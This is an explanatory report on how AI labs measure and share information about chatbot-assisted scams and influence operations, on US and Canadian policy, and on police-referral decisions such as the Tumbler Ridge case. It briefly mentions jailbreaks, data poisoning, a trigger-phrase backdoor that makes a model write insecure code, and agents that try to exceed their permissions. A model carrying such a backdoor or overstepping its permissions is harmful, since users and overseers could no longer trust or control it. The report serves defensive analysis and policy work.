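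| 2 | Several platforms, but no breakout into real communities | The comments from Bogus Bylines |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian network |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The articles from Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | A public response from a political figure | Dark Clark's school hoax |

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. The rating does not measure how many people saw the material or changed their minds. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put the network's operation in Category 3 because it found no mainstream news outlets that had picked up its material. An operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina typically got fewer than ten reactions to its Facebook posts, but it reached the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites ran some of its articles.

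The two labs may also apply the scale differently. Anthropic kept an operation directed by the United Arab Emirates in Category 3 because a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or policy impact. OpenAI's report shows neither for its Argentine case. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing cases from one lab than for comparing the labs.

View counts are easier to understand but also easy to fake. A platform built with Claude to manipulate Malaysian elections let its operators set a number of artificial views for each politician, and they requested one million for the prime minister's account. Coverage by an independent news outlet is better evidence because an editor had to accept the story. Some of Dark Clark's forgeries prompted official denials and fact-checks, which show that a claim reached people who thought it needed an answer, but not that the public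 believed it.

Operators want to impress their bosses, so their own reports are poor evidence that an operation succeeded. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for press coverage that matched the operators' claims, and found it for the school hoax. That coverage is better evidence for the later steps of the hoax than for the first, because a news story about an event at a school doesn't prove that a forged email caused it.

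AI's contribution is harder still to isolate. The best clue comes from the Rybar case, where a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt and six X accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that account size probably mattered more than the use of AI. This is sensible, although follower counts don't explain the whole gap, since the larger account got about 25 views for every 100 followers and the smaller one got about seven. One batch of tweets also can't show how well human writers would have done with the same accounts.

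In the Iranian case, AI may have mattered more. Linvill told Huo that a few years ago, an operation like this would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

Reach is also the wrong measure for a campaign meant to silence one person. By the Chinese user's count, fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments, a poor result for propaganda. But the same program's operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of a living dissident, and the user reported that some targets had become less active or given up. OpenAI gave this case no Breakout rating.

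Labs publish reports on some operations that had no visible effect. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes posts from China opposing US data centers and reports no meaningful spread beyond the operation. Related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, so OpenAI was investigating people who were also attacking its reputation. The case still gave early warning of the narratives that operators were testing.

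### Why fraud losses can rarely be tied to a model

Fraud seems easier to measure than persuasion because money leaves the victim's account, but the lab that has the scammer's prompts usually can't see that account. To measure both Cambodian scams, OpenAI relied largely on the scammers' own words.

Some of those words were forecasts, such as the "kill" value, which was the amount the scammers hoped to extract in a final payment. Adding up these values wouldn't show how much they received. OpenAI's description of Date Bait also doesn't clearly separate people who were in contact with the scammers from people who paid them. It first refers to a scam "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its section on impact mentions hundreds of "targets" at a time, and OpenAI warns there that it can't confirm the figures. In the one letter OpenAI reproduces, the scammers demanded 20.5 million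 rupiah, which is roughly $1,200, but the caption converts it to $12,000.

The bank can confirm a payment but not who or what wrote the messages that led to it. Investigators could sometimes link payments to messages. For example, False Witness messages drafted with ChatGPT told victims to send cryptocurrency. If such a message included the receiving address, and the currency has a public ledger, anyone could look up payments to that address. OpenAI doesn't report trying this, and the total could include payments from victims whom the scammers cheated without ChatGPT.

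Even a confirmed loss would not show how much the model contributed. Suppose a gang takes $30,000 a month, then adopts a chatbot and takes $45,000. If it started buying targeted ads in the same month, the extra $15,000 could have come from either change. This problem arises in Date Bait, where OpenAI thinks targeted ads were a key reason people responded. Human workers also ran much of the scam, and romance scams were common long before chatbots.

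### Which tips led to action?

In the No Bell operation, a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a ChatGPT account that was probably in Russia. Meta banned the operation's Facebook Pages, which posed as African news outlets, and OpenAI banned the account. The two companies had different evidence. Facebook's records showed that people in Russia and Ukraine were managing some of the Pages. The ChatGPT prompts showed a writer following a manager's instructions in Russian and trying to annoy President Trump's team by proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize.

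The bans didn't remove the published articles, which only the websites that ran them could take down. Many of these articles appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr. Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed.

In the Kenyan campaign, OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to remove a Claude account, which is the clearest case of one lab's tip leading to a ban at another. The campaign reached only Category 1, so it's hard to know whether the tip prevented much harm or just arrived early.

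Bogus Bylines led to a removal less directly. OpenAI didn't name the outlets that had published the articles, but journalists identified some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, which has since taken down the author pages, according to Huo. Posts by another persona were still in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, when Huo's article appeared. Anyone can post there without staff review.

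Evidence that labs' tips lead to arrests is harder to find. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers seven operations but describes no arrest or social network takedown as the result of a tip from OpenAI. It shows only that OpenAI closed the accounts it found and that, in one case, Meta closed some too. Police may have acted later or without publicity.

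## Which bodies pass threat information between companies and governments?

When OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan campaign, both companies had investigators who could understand the information and act on it. A small bank or a town's water utility may have no such investigators and may not know whom to contact at a lab. Standing exchanges can put them in touch with one. In the United States, the best-established kind is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats.

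### How an ISAC works

The Clinton administration called for information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) in the 1990s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, so the government needed them to share information about the threats they saw. Finance, health care, water and information technology now have their own centers, and so do state and local governments. Members typically pay a fee, agree to keep information confidential and receive warnings from the center's analysts.

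Suppose Martin's bank belongs to FS-ISAC, the center for financial companies, and finds three more customers who paid the same fake trading site.

1. The bank sends FS-ISAC the site's address, the dates and a short description of the scheme. It leaves out the customers' names and asks the center not to identify the bank.

2. The center's analysts compare the address with other members' submissions. If two other banks have reported it, the analysts can combine the three accounts without revealing who supplied them.

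3. The analysts add a label that limits how far recipients may pass the warning, then send it to members.

4. Other banks warn their customers about the site and look for similar payments.

Anonymity helps because a company that admits it was attacked may be sued or lose customers. But recipients can't call an anonymous bank with questions, so the center has to relay them.

Most centers take their labels from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams.

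| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels depend on trust and membership agreements. The labels encourage companies to share, but they can stop a warning from reaching the lab that could use it. If FS-ISAC marked the trading site's address TLP:AMBER, a member bank that suspected the scammers were using ChatGPT would need permission before telling OpenAI.

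Many centers also send indicators in STIX, a standard format that software can read, through a protocol called TAXII. A bank's security tools can then load a thousand malicious addresses without anyone retyping them. The 2021 version of STIX has standard entries for things like web addresses, files and attackers but not for chatbot prompts, although users can define their own entries.

Threats often affect several industries, so the centers also exchange information with each other through the National Council of ISACs. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology center, describes this exchange as robust and says it has dedicated forums for threats involving AI.

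### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The labs have an exchange of their own. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change its behavior.
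- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about the people involved, their methods and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, attacking computers or acting autonomously.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *Progress Update* adds that the exchange helped members develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" biology and cybersecurity prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

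The update gives neither the number of exchanges nor an example of an attack that one prevented. Longpre and colleagues' doubts about sharing between labs don't contradict the Forum's account, because the exchange is confidential and they held their interviews within months of the agreement. But the Forum's account is the only evidence outsiders have that the exchange works.

The Forum plans to test voluntary sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other developers of frontier models. It doesn't appear to have announced that the test has begun. Opening the exchange to other labs would help because attackers can move to a lab that hasn't heard about them. It would still leave out most providers, including the small software company whose chatbot first spoke to Martin.

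The members also share information about a problem that affects their own commercial interests. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese rivals' attempts to copy their models. The usual technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company that wants millions of answers may open fake accounts to collect them, so a lab can treat the collection as unauthorized access. Labs that investigate such cases can also find other abuse, as Anthropic did when it investigated Moonshot.

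### Do scams and influence operations qualify?

The Forum's definition of threats covers threats to models, such as break-ins, but doesn't clearly cover a person who uses a model normally to threaten somebody else. The Forum also describes the agreement as "narrowly scoped" to manage major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

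The table applies the published categories to cases from earlier sections. The Forum hasn't ruled on any of them.

| Case | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that extracts information about biological weapons | Yes | It is a vulnerability with a possible large-scale harm |
| A hacker using stolen API keys | Probably | The hacker has unauthorized access to a model |
| The 2025 Chinese espionage campaign | Probably | The attackers manipulated Claude into an advanced cyberattack |
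| Martin's romance scam | Probably not | The scammers asked for translations and friendly messages |
| Dark Clark, the Russian influence operation | Probably not | The operators mainly asked for help with paperwork |

If Martin's scammers had found a reliable way to make a model write extortion threats, that method might still count as a vulnerability. A lab could then share the method without identifying the scammers. This would help other labs fix their models, but not find the same people among their own users.

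Labs can share ordinary abuse cases in other ways. The Forum has tried out briefings for researchers at other member companies on the lessons of OpenAI's threat reports, which cover many scams and influence operations. OpenAI and Anthropic can also contact each other directly, as they did over Kenya. These arrangements depend on someone deciding that a case is worth sharing, and a scam that takes $40,000 from a retired surveyor may not seem important enough.

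### What the US government has tried

The government has started or proposed at least five efforts since January 2025.

| Effort | Date | Main purpose | Takes reports of abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | January 2025 | Guide voluntary sharing about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities | Some cyber incidents |
| AI-ISAC | Proposed July 2025 | Share information about AI security threats | Probably, if it opens |
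| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Ordered June 2026, launched that July | Find, confirm and fix software vulnerabilities | Not its purpose |
| AI task force | Met November 12, 2026 | Develop policy and coordinate agencies | Not its purpose |
| FBI Countershift | November 30, 2026, to March 1, 2027 | Help organizations prepare for attacks and contact the FBI | Yes, for cyberattacks |

The playbook came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA-led partnership of government agencies and companies. It explains how partners can share information voluntarily, what protections apply and what CISA will do with the information. Labs' forms often leave such details unclear.

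In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with two other federal offices. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about new phishing schemes or malicious software.

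The AI information-sharing center was still in development in February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was circulating and that he knew of no timeline. The administration wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government doesn't appear to have announced the center's opening since then.

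A White House task force had taken up some of the same questions by November. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said it had formed three subcommittees, covering work with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. On November 12, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. They also discussed standards for what AI developers should report, but adopted no rule and offered no new legal protection.

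CISA already has relationships with many of these companies, but the White House has left it out of public discussions of the task force. Experts are concerned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

Countershift offers organizations more immediate help. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, and the campaign is open to businesses of any size, local governments, utilities and police departments. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) lists six subjects on which the FBI will advise participants. One is the theft of passwords and access keys built into software, which is how attackers got keys in several cases in Anthropic's September report. Another is attackers who pose as job applicants, employees or vendors, often with AI tools.

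The campaign also aims to put attacked organizations in touch with FBI cyber teams faster. Most businesses deal with their local field office only after an attack. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, December 1, 2026) quotes Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division on the main reason for hurrying: "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others." The campaign is too new for anyone to know whether it has produced earlier reports. It focuses on computer attacks, so a victim like Martin would still use the FBI's internet crime portal.

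### Software flaws and abuse reports

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on June 2, 2026, because advanced models can find weaknesses in software very quickly. It is not a place to report AI abuse. The Treasury leads it, and AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. A separate section of the order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

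In July, the White House announced a coordination group in which AI developers and essential services would share the vulnerabilities they discovered and avoid duplicating work. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, but that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, didn't name them. Verdict, a business technology publication, has since reported that Gold Eagle, a government program under the same order as the group, is receiving vulnerability reports and deciding which are most urgent.

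Suppose a lab's model finds a weakness in the software that hospitals use for patient records. The lab reports it, the software's maker confirms it and writes a patch, and every hospital installs the patch. The participants mainly have to keep the weakness secret until the patch is ready. They don't have to identify an attacker, because there may not be one.

Now suppose a criminal asks the same model to write threatening emails to one of those hospitals. The lab needs to find the criminal's account and the hospital needs a warning, probably within hours. A patch won't solve the problem. The report may contain private conversations and the name of a suspect who turns out to be innocent, so a body that is good at confirming software bugs may not have the rules and skills to handle it.

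Some cases involve both, such as when an attacker uses AI to find a new weakness and then exploits it. Google believes this happened with the zero-day exploit it reported. The clearinghouse could help fix the software, but investigators would still have to find the other victims.

AI agents can do harm without any flaw that a software maker could patch. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organizations led by NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, and no single company would control the findings. The companies would also quickly notify affected organizations and turn what they learned into tests and detection rules for others.

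*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who thinks near misses would be the most valuable part of SAFE. An agent that tries to exceed its permissions and fails rarely makes the news, but other companies running similar agents would want to know about it. This is a good argument for using SAFE to learn from accidents, but it's less clear that SAFE would help with deliberate abuse, since the draft concentrates on failures of models, safeguards and oversight rather than on identifying criminals. In August, SAFE was still a proposal, and its backers were inviting others to help write the rules.

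### Does AI need its own center?

IT-ISAC opposed the government's plan for a new center soon after the AI Action Plan appeared. It pointed out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or customized malware. Existing centers look at all the threats to their members and know how their members' industries work. A hospital and a power company may face the same malware but have to respond differently, because the hospital has to keep treating patients and the power company has to keep the electricity on.

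IT-ISAC also noted that the government can already share intelligence about AI threats through these centers. If officials aren't doing so, a new organization won't necessarily change that.

IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new center could compete with it for members and attention, but its argument is still strong when the task is to warn potential victims. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC for state and local governments, has already shown that an existing network can work with a lab. In September 2026, it announced a pilot in which governments would use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The pilot doesn't cover abuse reports. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, so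 they're unlikely to want to monitor another center.

Supporters of a new center care more about getting information from the labs and giving them intelligence in return. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want an AI-ISAC that connects frontier developers with national security agencies. They worry about attackers who secretly tamper with a model during training, for example by making it write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign government was planning this, but only the lab could inspect the training data. An ISAC for hospitals would have neither the intelligence nor access to the data.

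In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues more broadly for an "AI threat fusion center", where the government and AI companies would work together. Hersman's main example is a dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5, over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Access returned on June 30, after an agreement. Hersman blames part of the confusion on the lack of shared facts and standard procedures, which left both sides inventing rules as they went.

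Hersman expects the problem to be worse in biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have ways to exchange unclassified information about them. Evidence of attempts to build biological weapons with AI is rare and often secret, and government and industry have no established way to share it. Several think tanks have made similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for instance, wants the government to designate one "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks.

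The two sides are partly describing different jobs. If a lab finds that someone is using its model to attack water utilities, WaterISAC is well placed to warn the utilities because it already has their contacts and trust. But WaterISAC can't search the lab's logs, and it would struggle to judge whether a strange prompt was a new attack or a student's homework. A small AI center that included the labs could check such signals and send the useful ones to the existing ISACs. That would meet most of IT-ISAC's objections, provided the center didn't try to build its own network of hospitals, banks and utilities.

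### What the 2015 law protects

Companies also want to know whether sharing could get them sued. The main US protection against such lawsuits is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, known as "CISA 2015" but separate from the agency called CISA. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government for cybersecurity purposes.

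The Act defines indicators broadly to include signs that someone is probing a network, ways to defeat a security control, and tricks that get a legitimate user to let an attacker in. A company that follows the Act's rules has a defense against lawsuits over sharing indicators. Before sharing one, it must remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

The Act also addresses antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly discussed which customers to refuse, someone might accuse them of colluding. Under the Act, companies don't break federal antitrust law by exchanging indicators for cybersecurity purposes, though it doesn't allow them to fix prices or divide up a market. The Frontier Model Forum says its own legal arrangements ensure that members comply with antitrust rules.

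These protections suit a lab that has found hackers using its model to break into a company's network, but they suit Martin's case much less well, because a romance scam may involve no attack on a computer and the Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. A lab that wanted to share the scammers' details with a bank might have to rely on its privacy policy and ordinary law. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives banks separate legal protection when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering, but a lab can't simply join that exchange because it isn't a financial institution.

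The 2015 Act is also close to expiring. Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and has otherwise relied on short extensions. One ran to January 30, 2026. The House then backed another to September 30 (FDD, a Washington think tank, 2026). A temporary funding law in September moved the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). That deadline still stood on November 23, and no later extension appears to have passed by December 5.

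If the Act lapsed, companies could still share information, but the Act would protect only what they had shared before the lapse. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a company to wait or share less, even during an attack.

Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The standoff over renewal had already lasted more than a year when Starks (2026) wrote *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing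 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Some privacy advocates are wary of giving technology companies more legal protection. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* criticizes a Senate proposal that would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. The concern is reasonable because a company shouldn't escape responsibility for careless security by reporting the resulting attack. Legal protection that covers only sharing threat information avoids most of this problem, since victims can still sue over the careless security.

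### The missing shield in ANCHOR-CI

Companies lost another protection in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). For almost 20 years, CIPAC had let industry representatives and officials discuss security problems in private. After it closed, several industries stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government, according to their representatives. Their accounts are some of the better evidence that legal protection affects what companies say, although these representatives wanted the protection back.

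On July 1, 2026, CISA announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows four kinds of council: for single sectors, for problems that affect several sectors, for industries that don't fit neatly into one sector, and for regions. CISA could use the cross-sector type to set up a council on AI threats. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, by a former CISA official, argues that this is an improvement because an attack on a cloud service can harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at once.

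Like CIPAC, the new councils can meet without public notice, but ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protection that industry valued most. Under CIPAC, executives felt they could discuss incidents as a group without exposing their companies to antitrust or regulatory trouble, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Smart Cities Dive that the government needs to address this legal exposure if it wants candid conversations. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC was also concerned that ANCHOR-CI runs for only two years at a time, though the department can renew it indefinitely.

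If the 2015 Act also expires, companies will have a place to meet but less legal protection for what they share there. The Act covers technical indicators exchanged at a meeting, but probably not a frank discussion of why a company's defenses failed.

### Exchanges for scams and child safety

The Global Signal Exchange deals mainly with consumer fraud, unlike the ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet addresses, announced it in October 2024. Participants contribute signals such as the addresses of scam websites, and others compare them with their own records. At the launch, Google said it had already shared more than 100,000 addresses linked to dishonest merchants.

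This design suits Martin's case because it starts with the trading site's address, which he has. His bank or the social network could submit the address, and a participating lab could search for it in its users' prompts. If the scammers had asked a chatbot to write messages containing the link, the lab might find their account without recognizing the style of Elena's letters. A match would only be a lead, since a potential victim might have pasted the same address into a chatbot to ask whether the site was safe.

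Google gives the exchange a direct connection to a major AI lab, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among its founders. Google may be using the signals only to protect its search results, advertisements and other older products, without checking them against conversations with Gemini.

Lantern applies a similar method to child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in November 2023 because offenders often meet children on one service, such as a game, and move them to another. When a participant finds an account that breaks its rules against exploitation, it can share an email address, a username, the digital fingerprint of an abusive image or a coded phrase. Recipients must investigate for themselves before they close an account.

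During Lantern's trial, the file-storage company Mega shared links it had removed for violating its child safety rules. Meta used them to start a wider investigation and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. Few exchanges have published such a clear example of one company's signal leading to action at another.

Google and Meta, which train AI models, were among Lantern's first participants, along with services such as Discord, Roblox and Snap. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in that first group. Lantern's signals could be useful to any lab, because people usually need an email address to open a chatbot account. If a game company banned someone for grooming children and shared their email address through Lantern, a lab could check whether the same person had been asking its model for help.

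## When must a lab tell the police or a regulator?

In the United States and Canada, a lab that finds a user planning to hurt someone usually has no legal duty to tell the police. The lab decides whether to make a referral, which means passing information about the user to the police or another authority. US law does require labs to report child sexual abuse material, and newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require them to tell regulators about certain serious incidents. None of these laws covered OpenAI's decision in June 2025, the most controversial referral decision so far.

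### The Tumbler Ridge account

That month, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer her. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

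Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen people at OpenAI reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that represents plaintiffs, so it isn't a neutral source. But OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

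On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She injured about 25 others before killing herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who come back, but it didn't detect her. The company discovered her second ChatGPT account only after her name became public, and then gave the account to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't include when the user opened the second account or what she wrote there, so it's unclear whether that account contained a stronger warning than the first.

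The word "imminent" made the threshold very hard to meet. The shooting took place more than seven months after the ban. Even if she had told ChatGPT in June exactly what she would do in February, a reviewer applying the test strictly could have decided that the attack was not imminent.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

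According to the letter, the work with experts dates to "several months" before February 26, so OpenAI had apparently begun changing its criteria before the shooting. If it had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have found this one in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review. A lab that lowers its threshold should probably recheck its most serious old cases, since the people involved may still be dangerous.

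OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the public doesn't know how many referrals concerned violence, which countries they went to, or how often the police found a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

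In October, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will be more careful with information when recent chats contain warning signs. These changes may make an attack harder to plan, but they don't involve reporting the user to anyone outside OpenAI.

### What Canada has done since

Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old girl shot in the head and neck while trying to lock the school library's door, then sued OpenAI, according to Global News. On September 22, British Columbia announced its own lawsuit in California over the company's failure to notify the police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to create "a pathway to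 human accountability for AI’s actions", according to the Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026).

The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and the shooter's conversations with its products. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to an October 2026 report by The Canadian Press. Until the court decides, outsiders can't easily judge whether the reviewers in June 2025 misread the conversations or faced a difficult case.

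Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would cover large chatbot services as well as social networks and create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. The bill would require the commission to write guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

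This standard is much lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025, because a suspicion of risk is enough and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. But the guidelines would describe what companies *should* do, and the bill's list of duties for chatbot operators does not include notifying the police.

Chatbot operators would have other duties:

- If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
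- The operator would have to give the commission its criteria for notifying the police, if it had any, along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances.
- It would have to publish most of this information, but not the circumstances or anything that could harm an investigation.
- Users would need an easy way to flag certain failures, and the operator would have to acknowledge each flag.

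The publication rule could be the most useful of these. The public knows OpenAI's referral total only because the company chose to announce it, and can't compare it with other labs' totals.

Employees could also make submissions to the commission and ask it to keep their identities confidential. This might help someone who believes their company isn't complying with the law. It would be less useful to an employee who disagreed with a decision not to call the police, because that decision wouldn't breach any duty in the bill.

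The bill would require a social network that removes content inciting violence to preserve it for a year. It has no matching rule for a chatbot company that bans a user over a violent conversation, so the company might delete the conversation before the police ask for it.

The bill is still some way from becoming law. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that, as of December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one more day of testimony to hear and planned to consider amendments in the new year. Much of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member of parliament who cited a government estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. Even if the bill passed early in 2027, the police guidelines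 might not appear until 2028.

### Users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons or biological weapons. Experts who later reviewed the answers judged some "deadly accurate". As in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, according to *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026).

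OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons and that it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of major labs, as well as policy advisers and weapons researchers. Pearl mentions no attack by any of the banned users.

A few hundred cases are few enough for trained staff to read each one in full. Many of these users were probably curious or testing the chatbot, and a crime novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner could all ask how much of a substance would kill an adult. But if a user asks about a poison, then about what a coroner would test for, and then about a relative's medication, the lab should do more than ban them, even if they never say when the crime would happen.

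Anthropic, by contrast, told government authorities about the biology platform it investigated in 2026, even though it thought the scientists using the platform might have meant no harm. The two cases aren't identical, since Anthropic was dealing with a military research institute and an organized attempt to evade its restrictions. Still, the different responses suggest that whether the authorities hear about a dangerous request depends partly on which company receives it.

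### Why a lower threshold might save lives

The best argument for making more referrals is that the police may already have evidence the lab lacks. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the RCMP said officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns, which they later returned. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this. A conversation that looked like a dark fantasy to them might have looked more serious to an officer with the family's file.

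A ban also does little to protect people from offline harm. It may even make the danger worse, because the lab can't see any further evidence if the user moves to another service. After OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge user's first account, it didn't recognize that a second account belonged to the same person.

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities, so each company decides for itself and faces no set consequences if it decides wrongly. A company also has reasons to stay quiet, since referrals take staff time and may lead to awkward questions about what its chatbot told the user.

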